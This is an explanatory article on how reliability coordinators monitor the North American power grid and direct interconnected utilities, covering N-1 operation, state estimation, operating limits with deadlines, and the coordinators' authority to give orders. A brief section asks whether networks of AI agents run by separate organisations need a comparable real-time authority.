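# Reliability coordinators and real-time authority over interconnected utilities

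## How an interconnected power grid is run, and by whom

A reliability coordinator is the organisation with the highest operating authority over a region of the North American power grid. Its staff monitor, around the clock, high-voltage lines and power stations owned by many separate utilities. They can order those utilities to change their operations, and even to cut off some of their own customers. Fewer than twenty organisations hold the role across the United States and Canada. Utilities accept their authority because a fault on one company's equipment can cause a blackout in another company's territory several states away within minutes, sometimes seconds.

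The North American power grid has no single owner. In 2003, nearly 3,500 utility organisations shared it, with more than 200,000 miles of line at 230,000 volts or above and about 950,000 megawatts of generating capability, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The report was the official inquiry into a failure that cut power to about 50 million people. The grid now serves nearly 400 million people, according to the *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules.

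Several large grids, called Interconnections, serve the United States and Canada. All the generators in an Interconnection run in step, so a fault in one place affects flows throughout it. The Eastern Interconnection covers roughly the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada. The Western covers the rest, apart from most of Texas, which has its own. Engineers now usually count Quebec as a fourth. Only a few direct-current links join one Interconnection to another, and trouble in one seldom reaches the next. The 2003 blackout, for example, stayed inside the Eastern Interconnection.

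### Why utilities on one grid share its failures

Within an Interconnection, generation must equal demand at every instant. Electricity moves at close to the speed of light, and in 2004 there was no economical way to store it in large quantities. Big batteries have since eased the problem, notably in California and Texas, but someone still has to charge or discharge them at the rate that closes the gap between generation and demand. All the generators in an Interconnection run at a common frequency of 60 cycles a second, which rises when they produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. A power station failure in Georgia therefore slows machines in Manitoba very slightly. Large swings in frequency can damage turbine blades, and if the frequency drops far enough, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. Operators call this load shedding,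 whether a relay or a person does it.

Alternating current also divides among all the paths between the generators and the customers, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to the current). A gas company can direct its flow with valves, and a telephone exchange can route a call, but the devices that could steer alternating current cost too much for general use. Suppose a power station sells 900 megawatts to a distant city, and three lines join the two, each belonging to a different utility. If the lines have equal impedance, each carries 300 megawatts. If the third has twice the impedance of the others, the split is 360, 360 and 180. The contract doesn't affect either split, so even if the seller pays only the first utility for the use of its line, the other two lines still carry most of the power.

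A power line heats up as it carries power, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. If it sags too close to a tree, current can jump across, and protective equipment then disconnects, or "trips", the line. So every line has a limit on how much power it should carry, usually one for normal conditions and a higher one for emergencies. Operators keep flows under these limits mainly by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others.

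A contingency is the sudden loss of a line or a generator. The central rule of grid operation, called N-1, is that the grid must be able to survive the worst single contingency that could happen next. Suppose three equal lines together carry 900 megawatts, and each has an emergency limit of 500 megawatts. If one trips, the remaining two carry 450 megawatts each, which is within their limits, so this satisfies N-1. In general, a transfer over *n* equal lines, each with emergency limit *R*, satisfies N-1 if it is no larger than (*n* − 1) × *R*, which is 1,000 megawatts in this example.

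But once a line has tripped, *n* is two and the safe transfer is only 500 megawatts, while the city is still drawing 900. The rule allows for this loss and every customer still has power, but losing a second line would put 900 megawatts on a line built for 500. Operators therefore have to work out the new worst contingency at once and prepare for it. Under the NERC policy in force in 2003, they had at most 30 minutes to do so. Here they must get 400 megawatts from generators in or near the city or, failing that, cut off 400 megawatts of customer demand. In a few places, operators follow a stricter rule and prepare for two simultaneous losses, for instance around a dense city or where two lines share towers and a single lightning strike could take out both.

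If they do nothing and a second line trips, the third soon follows. On a real network the 900 megawatts then shift at once to whatever longer routes remain, through the systems of neighbours who had no part in the sale, and some of those lines overload too. This chain of failures, in which each loss overloads or destabilises what remains, is called a cascade. Overheating is only one way a cascade can spread. Motors and transformers need reactive power, the part of alternating current that sustains their electric and magnetic fields. Reactive power does not travel far on heavily loaded lines, so voltage can collapse in a city that loses a nearby generator. Generators can also fall out of step with one another, and the grid may then break into islands, each with too much or too little generation.

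Grid problems develop at very different speeds. A line may take many minutes to overheat, while a loss of stability can develop in a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second. Control-room operators can act on the slower problems, which is why the half-hour for restoring N-1 matters so much. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force observed that most potential problems begin as small local ones, and that operators can usually contain them by restoring N-1 within that time. It added that when several contingencies strike one area, they are probably connected and planners should have anticipated them.

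The N-1 rule costs some companies more than others. It limits the three lines to 1,000 megawatts, though they could physically carry 1,500. A seller with cheap power and a waiting buyer loses income on the unused 500 megawatts every hour of the year. But if the seller were allowed to use that capacity and a line failed, everyone on the Interconnection would bear the consequences.

### The bodies that run the grid and the bodies that regulate it

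Each balancing authority continuously keeps generation and demand equal in one area, allowing for agreed imports and exports. In 2003 the industry called these areas control areas, and there were about 140 of them in North America. In a 2026 filing on the paperwork its rules create, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) counted 97 balancing authorities in the United States, based on NERC's registry of July 2025.

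A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines of one area, switching equipment in and out of service and watching loadings and voltages. It is often a utility that also owns the lines, but owning and operating them are separate jobs. FERC counts 337 transmission owners and 166 transmission operators.

Much of the continent also has a market operator, called an independent system operator (ISO) or regional transmission organisation (RTO). FERC authorised these bodies as it opened the industry to competition in the 1990s, when utilities that had owned everything from the power station to the meter began to separate those businesses. An ISO or RTO runs its region's wholesale electricity market and manages the region's reliability, both a day ahead and in real time. It directs the operation of its members' transmission lines but owns none itself.

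Regulators oversee the grid but do not operate it from control rooms. NERC, a non-profit corporation, writes and enforces the reliability standards. It shares that work with six Regional Entities, listed in NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025): the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation, the Texas Reliability Entity and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. In the United States, FERC, a federal agency, oversees them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, while NERC and the Regional Entities develop and implement the standards, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*. A standard binds American utilities only after FERC approves it, and FERC can also enforce it on its own. Canadian provinces make their own arrangements.

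### What a reliability coordinator is

NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in NERC Reliability Standards* defines a Reliability Coordinator as the entity with the highest level of authority that is responsible for the reliable operation of the Bulk Electric System, roughly the lines at 100,000 volts and above and the generators that feed them. Under this definition, the coordinator has a wide-area view of that system and the tools, procedures and authority to prevent or mitigate emergencies, both in next-day analysis and in real time. Its purview is broad enough for it to calculate interconnection reliability operating limits, which may depend on equipment that no single transmission operator can see. Exceeding one of these limits could set off instability or a cascade.

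The last part separates the coordinator from the operators below it. In the example of the three lines, each transmission operator sees its own line carrying 300 megawatts, well below its limit of 500. After the first trip, two of them see 450, still within the limit. Each balancing authority may be in perfect balance throughout. Someone has to look at all the lines together to see that one more fault would now black out the city. The coordinator does that for its own area and as much of its neighbours' areas as it needs, and it can direct the operators concerned to fix the problem when they do not do so themselves.

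The definition also limits a coordinator's work to today and tomorrow. Other bodies, including 62 planning coordinators by FERC's count, study what the grid will need in later years.

A reliability coordinator can order a utility to change its operations in real time, for example by turning up a generator. NERC does not give such orders, but it can penalise a utility for having run its system unsafely in the past. The coordinator does not write the standards or audit compliance with them, and if a utility ignores its order, others decide the penalty. NERC's standards also bind the coordinator, which can breach them like any utility.

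A reliability coordinator does not own transmission lines by virtue of its role. The same organisation can hold other roles too, which confuses outsiders. PJM Interconnection, a market operator that grew out of a mid-Atlantic power pool formed in 1935, held several in 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. In the eastern part of its territory, PJM was both the control area operator and the reliability coordinator for ten utilities. From a western office, it was the reliability coordinator for companies such as American Electric Power, which ran their own control areas. PJM could therefore call as a market operator, control area operator or reliability coordinator, and the recipient's duty to comply depended on which role PJM was acting in.

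### From voluntary rules to security coordinators

The industry founded NERC in 1968, under a slightly different name, after a blackout across the Northeast in November 1965. For its first decades it was a voluntary body whose members set operating policies and relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get everyone to follow them. The regional councils beneath it had developed separately, each to suit its own utilities. Michehl Gent, then NERC's president, told a federal panel in 1997 that nobody had meant the regions to be alike, since nobody had thought of sending power from Minneapolis to Florida.

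Under competition, people began to consider making reliability rules mandatory. According to NERC's own chronology, it published a plan in 1993, "NERC 2000", that recommended mandatory compliance with its policies, though it had no power to compel anyone. In 1996, two major blackouts struck the western United States. In response, some members of the western regional council voluntarily agreed to pay fines if they broke certain reliability standards.

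The panel that heard Gent was a Department of Energy advisory task force, which first met on 16 January 1997. *DOE Electric Reliability TF Meeting Minutes* (Beardsworth, 1997) describes the coordinator's role as it was being created. Don Benjamin, NERC's director of operations, explained that about 150 nearly autonomous control areas had run the grid until then, on the principle that each would keep its problems inside its own boundaries. That was getting harder as new companies entered the market and gained access to the lines. The industry was therefore adding a layer of 22 "security coordinators" above the control areas to analyse the effect of scheduled power transfers, coordinate emergency operations such as relieving overloaded lines, and manage a data network between regions. They were to hold their first meeting that February.

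Karl Stahlkopf of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, then explained the causes of the western outage of 10 August 1996. The system was under stress in the heat and short of reactive support, and nobody had studied the conditions in which the trouble began. The operators did not know that the system was insecure. According to the minutes, no one had the "big picture", a phrase Benjamin had put at the top of his list of goals.

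The minutes suggest that both the 1996 blackouts and the electricity market led to the creation of the coordinators. Benjamin's stated reason was the market. Stahlkopf did not think restructuring had caused the August outage, but he did blame a financial incentive, since cheap hydroelectric power from the Northwest had produced unusual flows. The blackouts showed the danger of having no one monitor the whole grid, and the market seemed likely to increase that danger. The coordinators also lacked the means to do their job at first. When a member asked whether they could handle tens of thousands of transactions an hour, Benjamin answered, "We'll have to. We probably can't today". NERC had kept computer models of the grid up to date for years, but operators could not yet consult them in real time.

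By 2003 the coordinators were called "reliability coordinators", and there were 18 of them. Compliance with reliability standards was still voluntary, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called mandatory standards the most important of its 46 recommendations. Congress made the standards mandatory in August 2005 through section 215 of the Federal Power Act, and in 2006 FERC certified NERC to write and enforce them. A few months before Congress acted, the NERC board had adopted a numbered standard for the coordinator's role. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2005) required each regional organisation to establish one or more coordinators, and a coordinator that delegated tasks remained responsible for them.

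The newest list of names that NERC has published with a date is from July 2022. NERC (2022) listed 17 organisations, here sorted by Interconnection:

| Interconnection | Reliability coordinators, July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Eastern | Florida Reliability Coordinating Council; ISO New England; Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO); New Brunswick Power; New York Independent System Operator; Independent Electricity System Operator (Ontario); PJM Interconnection; Saskatchewan Power; Southern Company Services; Southwest Power Pool; Tennessee Valley Authority; VACAR-South (the Carolinas) |
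| Western | Alberta Electric System Operator; BC Hydro; California Independent System Operator; Southwest Power Pool |
| Texas | Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) |
| Quebec | Hydro-Québec TransÉnergie |

Southwest Power Pool works in two Interconnections and so appears twice. Alberta's operator acts under provincial law. Eleven of the 17 are American, but FERC counted 12 American coordinators in the July 2025 registry; the extra one may be a later registration or a different way of counting. The total has barely changed since 2003, but the areas that coordinators cover have. In 2019, for example, the Western Interconnection was preparing to move to several coordinators, and NERC and the western Regional Entity asked FERC to approve additional requirements so that those coordinators would coordinate with one another.

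### Whose interests come first

The 2005 standard required the coordinator to put the reliability of its whole area and of the Interconnection before the interests of any other entity, including the utilities in its area, their customers, and its own parent company if it had one. In the same document, NERC gave preventing coordinators from favouring one market participant over another as a reason for having standards of conduct.

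The example of the three lines shows why the coordinator's independence matters. After the first trip, the coordinator tells generators in the city to produce 400 megawatts more and the distant power station to produce 400 less. The owner of the city generators gains a sale, quite possibly at a high price, and the owner of the distant station loses one. If the coordinator's own company owned either of them, every such order would be open to suspicion, including the honest ones. The utility receiving the order has half an hour at most to act, so it has to be able to trust the coordinator's motives without investigating them. The coordinator's data raises a similar problem, because information about which competitor's plant has just failed is worth money to a trader.

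The industry's answer in 2003 was that coordinators may operate a market but may not take part in it. An ISO can easily follow this rule because it has no power of its own to sell. The rule is harder for some other coordinators in the table. The Tennessee Valley Authority, BC Hydro and Saskatchewan Power own both power stations and lines, and Southern Company Services is part of a group that does. These companies have to separate the staff at the coordinator's desk from the colleagues who sell electricity, and outsiders depend on rules of conduct to maintain that separation.

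The effect of the written duty to put the Interconnection first is hard to judge. NERC auditors could check a coordinator's authority to direct others by asking for the documents, and NERC defined levels of non-compliance for coordinators that lacked that authority. It attached no such measure to the duty to put the Interconnection first. Later revisions dropped the sentence stating that duty, and the current standard, IRO-001-4, concerns the coordinator's responsibility to act or to direct others to act. Because loyalty, unlike authority, mostly leaves no documents to check, the remaining protection depends on who the coordinator is and what it is allowed to sell.

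### Networks of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching, writing and running code, sending messages or spending money. An agent network is many such agents, operated by different organisations, that exchange messages, tasks, payments or data. Each organisation controls its own agents and sees little of anyone else's, much as each transmission operator sees its own line. Does such a network need an authority comparable to a reliability coordinator, which could see across organisations and order them to act while a failure is still spreading, or can others supervise it only afterwards, by investigating, penalising and correcting? The answer depends on whether failures spread among agents as they do on a grid, whether anyone could see them spreading, and whether an order could arrive in time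 to matter.

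## The wide-area view and operating limits

Instruments in substations and power stations measure power flows, voltages and generator output, and signals from switches and circuit breakers show whether each is open or closed. Utilities collect these readings every few seconds and pass them to the reliability coordinator, whose software uses them to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed. If the predicted effects are serious enough, the coordinator has to act before any failure happens.

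### From meter readings to a picture of the grid

NERC's standards for this work carry the prefix IRO. In a March notice, FERC (2026) listed the current versions, including IRO-002-7 on monitoring, IRO-008-3 on analysis and IRO-010-5 on data. Under IRO-010-5, which took effect on 1 July 2025 according to NERC (2025), the coordinator specifies the data it needs and the utilities must supply them. In February, FERC (2026) approved a successor, IRO-010-6, which adds data on solar farms, batteries and other plants that feed the grid through power electronics. IRO-010-5 stays in force until the successor takes effect, which may be some years off. For Ontario, the provincial grid operator's calendar, *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (IESO, 2026), lists 1 April 2029.

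A coordinator loses its view of the system if its data links fail, so NERC's *IRO-002-7* requires backup equipment with separately routed connections in its main control centre. The previous version, *IRO-002-6*, specified that the backup be tested at least every 90 days and that repairs start within two hours of a failed test. Bad data can mislead an operator as much as missing data, so NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires coordinators to have a procedure for addressing the quality of the data they receive.

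Raw readings never quite agree with one another. Every meter has some error, some readings arrive late, and many points on the grid have no meter. A state estimator is software that turns these incomplete measurements into one consistent picture. It starts from a model of the grid, which records how the lines connect, what impedance each has and which breakers are closed. It then searches for the set of voltages across the grid that best explains the readings. In the usual method, the software picks the state *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

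*J* = Σ [(*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*)) / σᵢ]²

Here *z*ᵢ is the reading from meter *i*, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what that meter should read if the grid were in state *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. More precise meters therefore get more weight.

Suppose the city with three equal lines now imports 1,500 megawatts, and each line can carry 700 megawatts in an emergency. The meters on the lines read 505, 497 and 498 megawatts, and a fourth meter, for the city's total imports, reads 1,500. Because the lines are equal, the only unknown is the flow on each line. The best fit is 500 megawatts, which leaves mismatches of 5, −3, −2 and 0. If the meters are typically wrong by about 10 megawatts, *J* is 0.38. With four readings and one unknown, ordinary meter error would produce a *J* of about 3, so the software accepts the answer. A real estimator does the same with thousands of substations and unknowns.

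### Testing the next failure

Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. The software removes one line or generator from the model, recalculates the flows on everything that remains, compares them with the emergency limits, and then puts the element back and removes the next. For a quick answer, engineers add to each surviving line a fixed share of what the lost line was carrying. In the example, each survivor picks up half:

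500 + ½ × 500 = 750 megawatts

Every line is still within its limit, but the grid no longer satisfies N-1, because losing one line would leave each of the two remaining lines 50 megawatts over its limit. Those two lines can carry 2 × 700 = 1,400 megawatts between them, so imports must fall by 100 megawatts.

Coordinators decide how many failures to test. Many go beyond single losses and test for the loss of two lines on the same towers, a breaker that fails to open, or the loss of a gas pipeline that supplies several power stations. For some failures, which control rooms call unsolved contingencies, the calculation produces no answer. The operator then has to find out whether the model is faulty or whether no stable flow pattern could serve the demand after the failure, in which case voltage would collapse.

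Under IRO-008-3, coordinators must study each day's plans in advance and ensure that someone assesses the grid in real time, covering both its present state and its state after possible failures, at least once every 30 minutes. If an assessment shows that the grid exceeds a limit, or soon could, the coordinator must tell the affected transmission operators, balancing authorities and neighbouring coordinators. The drafting version, NERC's *Standard IRO-008-3* (2020), graded a single missed half-hour in a day as the mildest breach and three or more as severe. Much of the software runs far more often than required. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report* (2024), a review of how coordinators set their most important limits, found that those who monitor voltage stability in real time generally repeat the calculation every five to ten minutes.

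### When the model is wrong

Suppose one of the three lines trips before the coordinator has reduced the imports, and the signal from its breaker never arrives. The real flows are now 750, 750 and 0 megawatts, but the model still shows three lines in service.

The software still fits a single flow to all three line meters. The best fit is still 500 megawatts, but the mismatches are now 250, 250 and −500. *J* jumps from 0.38 to 3,750, about a thousand times what meter error could explain, and the software reports that it has no valid solution. On a real grid, where the equations are not linear, it may adjust its estimate repeatedly without settling. Estimators can discard a suspicious reading, but that doesn't help here because, without the zero, the other two line meters imply that 2,250 megawatts are flowing into a city whose own meter shows 1,500. All the readings are correct, but no state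 of the model can match them.

The remedy is to correct the model, usually by telephoning the line's operator to ask whether the line is in service. With two lines in the model, the solution is 750 megawatts on each and the mismatches disappear. Until the model is corrected, the coordinator has no contingency analysis either, because that analysis starts from the estimate. An error of this kind disabled the Midwestern coordinator's estimator on the day of the 2003 blackout.

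At 750 megawatts each, the two remaining lines would set off alarms in their owners' control rooms. The same failure is harder to notice when the city is importing 1,200 megawatts, because each remaining line then carries 600, below its limit of 700, and no meter shows a problem. But if one of those lines also failed, the other would have to carry all 1,200 megawatts. Only the contingency analysis, which has stopped running, would reveal this risk.

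### Limits that carry a deadline

A system operating limit (SOL) is a limit that operators use to judge the grid before and after a possible failure. NERC's definition covers equipment ratings, the highest and lowest acceptable voltages, and stability limits, which cap the power through some part of the grid so that generators stay in step and voltage stays stable. Since April 2024, a standard called FAC-011-4 has required every coordinator to use a common framework for deciding when the grid exceeds an SOL. Flows may exceed normal ratings only for as long as an emergency rating permits. After any single contingency, no line may exceed its highest emergency rating. In the example, the SOL is each line's rating of 700 megawatts, and the forecast of 750 exceeds it even though the line is carrying 500.

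The framework sets no deadline for operators to fix such a problem. A stricter rule applies to the interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL), an SOL whose violation "could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation, or Cascading outages" that harm the wider grid. Uncontrolled separation means the grid breaks into unplanned islands. Every IROL has its own Tv, the longest time the grid may exceed the limit before the risk to the Interconnection or to other coordinators' areas becomes unacceptable. Tv must be 30 minutes or less.

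Under IRO-009-2, a coordinator that identifies an IROL a day or more ahead must have a plan for staying within it, including load shedding if nothing else would work. If the grid exceeds the limit anyway, the coordinator must act, or direct others to act, to bring it back within the limit before Tv runs out. A separate standard prohibits transmission operators from exceeding an IROL for longer than Tv.

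Suppose studies show that losing a line would start a cascade whenever a city imports more than 1,400 megawatts, and the coordinator makes 1,400 an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) with a Tv, the longest time the limit may be exceeded, of 30 minutes. If imports reach 1,500 megawatts, the coordinator has half an hour to cut them by 100, even though every customer has power and every line is within its rating. If generators in the city can't supply the difference, some customers must lose power to prevent a blackout that may never happen. Operators call this pre-contingency load shedding, and they would find it hard to defend for a purely local risk. One coordinator told NERC that it made no sense to cut off 50 megawatts to prevent the possible loss of 100 when studies showed that the trouble would stay local.

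Most SOLs concern one transmission operator's equipment, and that operator is mainly responsible for them. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (Federal Register, 2011), FERC approved standards that no longer required coordinators to monitor any limits except IROLs. NERC had argued that two organisations should not have primary responsibility for the same thing. FERC later objected that coordinators' monitoring is a necessary backup because an SOL can become an IROL as conditions worsen. The duty returned in a version of IRO-002 that FERC approved in November 2015. IRO-002-6 requires coordinators to look for SOL breaches in their neighbours' areas as well as their own.

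### Slow failures, fast failures and the time available

The rules require action before a failure because a cascade often has a slow phase and a fast one. In the slow phase, minutes or hours pass between losses. The fast phase begins when each loss immediately causes another.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force dates the first problems of the 14 August 2003 blackout to 12:15. The first of three major Ohio lines failed at 15:05. Another line, Sammis–Star, tripped at 16:05:57, and within five minutes the failure was spreading across several states. A burst of failures hit Michigan at 16:10:36, and nine seconds later the Northeast separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. Operators had almost four hours before Sammis–Star tripped, but those last nine seconds were too short to complete a telephone call.

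Only automatic devices can act in the fast phase. Some are relays that shed load when frequency or voltage drops. Others, called remedial action schemes, carry out a prepared response to a particular failure, such as shutting down a generator the instant a certain line trips. People can influence the fast phase only through settings they choose beforehand. They can decide in advance when to arm a remedial action scheme, for example, and three coordinators have programmed scripts into their control systems to help with that.

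So a coordinator can use its authority only if it finishes in time:

time to detect + time to study + time to order + time to carry out < Tv

This condition explains why coordinators set IROLs in advance. With a limit of 1,400 megawatts already on the screen, operators can see a breach on the import meter within seconds, without a study. If the order takes four minutes, the generators in the city have about 25 minutes to produce another 100 megawatts. A plant that can add 5 megawatts a minute can do that in 20, so the coordinator doesn't have to cut off any customers.

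Suppose a storm has knocked out several lines, leaving the grid in a condition nobody has studied. The software takes 5 minutes to show a problem, the engineers take 15 to establish whether it threatens a cascade, and the order takes 3. That leaves 7 minutes, in which the same plant adds only 35 megawatts. The coordinator has to shed customer load to cover the other 65, and slower analysis would increase that amount. A coordinator that relied only on the required half-hourly assessment could use up the whole of Tv before it noticed a problem.

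NERC calls such an unforeseen state an IROL-like condition, and no standard sets an explicit deadline for ending one. All the coordinators NERC spoke to said they treat these conditions as urgently as a real IROL breach, but they count the time differently. One declares a "temporary IROL" while it studies the problem, and the 15 minutes it allows for the study count towards the 30 minutes allowed for ending the condition. Another starts counting only when its study has confirmed the danger, and even then would not shed load before a failure. Two neighbouring coordinators could therefore have deadlines 15 minutes apart in the same storm.

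Coordinators also asked whether the deadline is always worth keeping. For example, the grid might exceed a limit, and after 25 minutes it might be clear that generators already responding will solve the problem at minute 35. To comply, the coordinator must still cut off customers at minute 30, perhaps in dangerous cold, to end the violation five minutes sooner. In response, NERC's reviewers recommended more flexible criteria, at least for unforeseen conditions.

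The answer depends on how far the blackout would spread. Suppose each of the three lines fails once a year on average. The chance that one of them fails in a given five minutes is then about 1 in 35,000. Cutting off 100 megawatts for ten minutes is certain to deprive customers of about 17 megawatt-hours. If a failure would black out the city alone for a day, customers would lose 36,000 megawatt-hours. The expected loss from waiting is then about 1 megawatt-hour, so waiting is clearly better. But the 2003 blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand. If the blackout would spread that far and last a day, the expected loss from waiting is about 42 megawatt-hours, and the coordinator should cut off the 100 megawatts.

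The failure rate in that calculation is a guess, and it is probably too low for lines that have just taken on extra load or are in a storm, because they fail more often than usual. An operator at minute 25 can't work out the true odds, and a deadline fixed beforehand removes the need to. It also prevents a coordinator from continuing to wait for a generator that is repeatedly expected within minutes. However, a fixed deadline means that customers will sometimes lose power for no benefit. Based on the calculation, a rigid deadline seems to make sense only for limits that protect against a widespread failure, and coordinators disagree about which limits those are.

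### How differently coordinators set their limits

FERC had pointed out regional differences in how coordinators calculate IROLs, and a drafting team that began work in 2015 failed to agree on a remedy. A task force then wrote a guideline on methods, which NERC's committees approved in 2018. In 2022, staff from NERC and the six Regional Entities interviewed 16 of the 17 coordinators to find out what had changed. Only two had adopted any of the guideline's recommendations, and one had not heard of it before the interviews.

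The 16 coordinators had about 99 IROLs between them. Five had none, three had one each, and one had 44. Some of this variation reflects real differences between grids. Two coordinators strengthen their grids when planners identify an IROL, so a low number can reflect good investment. But the coordinators' methods would produce different results even on the same grid, and NERC warned that the differences in terms and methods ruled out one-to-one comparisons.

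The three lines show how. A study of cascades has to assume how much overload a line can bear before it trips. Some coordinators assume that it trips at 100 per cent of an emergency rating, and others at 115, 125 or even 140 per cent. They don't all start from the same rating either, since some lines have one for 15 minutes and another for two hours. If every coordinator used the 700-megawatt rating, the assumption alone would move the point at which losing one line leads to a cascade:

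| Overload at which the study assumes a line trips | City imports above which losing one line starts a cascade | Flow on each line before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of 700 MW | 1,400 MW | 467 MW |
| 115% | 1,610 MW | 537 MW |
| 125% | 1,750 MW | 583 MW |
| 140% | 1,960 MW | 653 MW |

With the city importing 1,500 megawatts, only the first coordinator would find a cascade. It would then decide whether the cascade is large enough to require an IROL. About half the coordinators do this by comparing the customer demand at risk with a threshold, and their thresholds range from 1,000 to 2,400 megawatts. If the threshold is 1,000 megawatts, losing this city calls for an IROL and a 30-minute deadline. If it is 2,000, the limit remains an ordinary SOL, which the coordinator must still manage but without that deadline.

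All five coordinators with no IROLs count a limit as an IROL only if it affects another transmission operator or another coordinator. One of them would not set an IROL even for large areas of instability inside its own territory. Several coordinators that do have IROLs apply the same test, so it can't fully explain why the five have none. Coordinators also differ in how many failures they study. One tests single failures and rarely two, while another will test five or more if necessary.

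Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. NERC defines cascading partly as a "widespread" interruption that spreads beyond an area "predetermined by studies", but nobody has defined "widespread". A study might show that a cascade would stop after two lines and 10 megawatts of lost demand, or six lines and 3,000 megawatts. Both stop within an area determined by studies, so the definition does not distinguish them.

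Coordinators also have an incentive to avoid identifying IROLs, because an IROL brings obligations under other standards, including stricter cyber security and more tree-cutting along lines. One coordinator counted 21 standards that refer to SOLs and IROLs, and another said that entities avoid IROLs because they "cost too much". Almost all the coordinators said that the standards discourage them from setting IROLs. The reviewers found several using labels such as "Serious SOL" and "SOL Plus", and suspected that some had chosen these to escape the extra duties. This is plausible, since one coordinator told them that it treats an SOL Plus as an IROL in everything but name.

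One coordinator set an IROL because a stuck breaker in its neighbour's area could endanger its own grid, and it asked the neighbour to help reduce the risk. The neighbour doesn't include stuck breakers in its studies, and the talks failed. A coordinator may therefore be shedding load to get back within a limit that its neighbour doesn't recognise, while the neighbour's actions make the breach worse.

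The coordinator for the Western Interconnection had recognised no interconnection reliability operating limits (IROLs) before 8 September 2011, when the loss of a single element led to the blackout of San Diego. The official inquiry nevertheless concluded that an IROL must have been violated that day. It treated an IROL as a dangerous condition of the grid that can exist even if no coordinator has set a limit in advance. Two coordinators now take the same view, and both reported themselves for breaches after dangerous conditions lasted longer than 30 minutes.

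NERC's reviewers proposed two options. NERC could define the terms properly and stop attaching other obligations to an IROL. Or it could drop IROLs from the standards and require coordinators to operate so that no likely failure causes instability, separation or a cascade, keeping the 30-minute cap as a separate rule. In favour of dropping them, the reviewers argued that a limit is only a means of preventing a cascade, and that software that continually measures how close the grid is to collapse may do this better than a limit calculated months earlier.

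But few coordinators have such software. Several have no real-time stability tools and monitor limits calculated in advance, using operating guides and sometimes spreadsheets. The available stability programs need so much manual input that coordinators find them too slow to use during an event. If the limit were dropped, these coordinators would have to do the study during the event. Neither proposal had replaced the existing duty by March 2026, when FERC still listed IRO-009-2, which requires plans for preventing IROL breaches, as currently effective.

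## The authority to direct other utilities

A coordinator that finds a city's imports 100 megawatts over a limit can rarely reduce them itself, because other companies usually own the generators and switches. The half-hour it has to act is useful only if those companies follow its instructions.

### The rule and the grounds for refusing

The obligation comes from IRO-001-4, a short standard in NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2015). The coordinator must act to protect the reliability of its area, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers (the companies that run the local wires to customers) must comply with these instructions. A company that cannot carry out an instruction must tell the coordinator.

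An Operating Instruction is a command from control-room staff to change or preserve the state of some part of the high-voltage grid. NERC's glossary excludes discussions of options from this definition. If a coordinator asks a power station whether it could spare 50 megawatts, that is not an order, and the station breaks no rule if it does not act.

A company may refuse an instruction only if it physically cannot comply, or if complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. For example, a gas turbine already at full output can't produce more, an operator should not re-energise a line while a crew is working on it, and a power station may have used up the running hours in its air-pollution permit. A company may not refuse because of cost, a contract to sell the power elsewhere, or a belief that the order is unnecessary, although how far a recipient may question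 an order before obeying it came into dispute in Louisiana in 2025. A company that refuses must be able to show auditors the requirement it relied on.

The duty to report gives the coordinator time to find an alternative. Suppose it has 25 minutes left and orders 100 megawatts from a plant in the city that can add 5 megawatts a minute. The plant can't deliver, but its staff take ten minutes to report this. An identical plant nearby can then add only 75 megawatts in the remaining 15 minutes, so the coordinator has to cut off 25 megawatts of customers, which a prompt report would have avoided.

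NERC grades breaches of many standards by seriousness, but it always rates a breach of any requirement in IRO-001-4 as "severe". This includes breaches by the coordinator, which can be penalized for failing to act. Companies must keep recordings of control-room calls for 90 days and other records for a year, so an auditor can check who said what. NERC's 2005 standard required coordinators to act within 30 minutes. IRO-001-4 has no time limit, so the firm deadline now comes from Tv, the time limit on exceeding an IROL.

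Coordinators' orders are binding in ordinary operation as well as in emergencies. NERC had planned to use a narrower term, "Reliability Directive", for orders given to deal with an emergency. FERC objected in November 2013 that directives should be "mandatory at all times, and not just during emergencies". NERC asked FERC to put off its decision while it revised the standards. In March 2015 NERC submitted the new set with its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2015) and moved to withdraw the old one. FERC's position fits the way coordinators work, since they give many of their orders before anything has failed. If only emergency orders were binding, a recipient could spend the half-hour arguing about whether there was an emergency. The disadvantage is that ignoring a minor routine instruction is now formally as serious as ignoring an order to prevent a blackout.

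### What a coordinator can order

The cheapest remedy is often to switch a line in or out. Suppose a city draws 450 megawatts over three lines, and the third has twice the impedance of the others. The lines carry 180, 180 and 90 megawatts. If storm damage has reduced the third line's limit to 80 megawatts, the coordinator can order the line's operator to disconnect it. The other two then carry 225 megawatts each. If one of them fails, the last carries 450, which is below its emergency limit of 500, so the grid still satisfies N-1. No generator has changed its output and no customer has lost power. If the city were drawing 900 megawatts, the same order would be a mistake, because losing one more line would put all 900 on the last.

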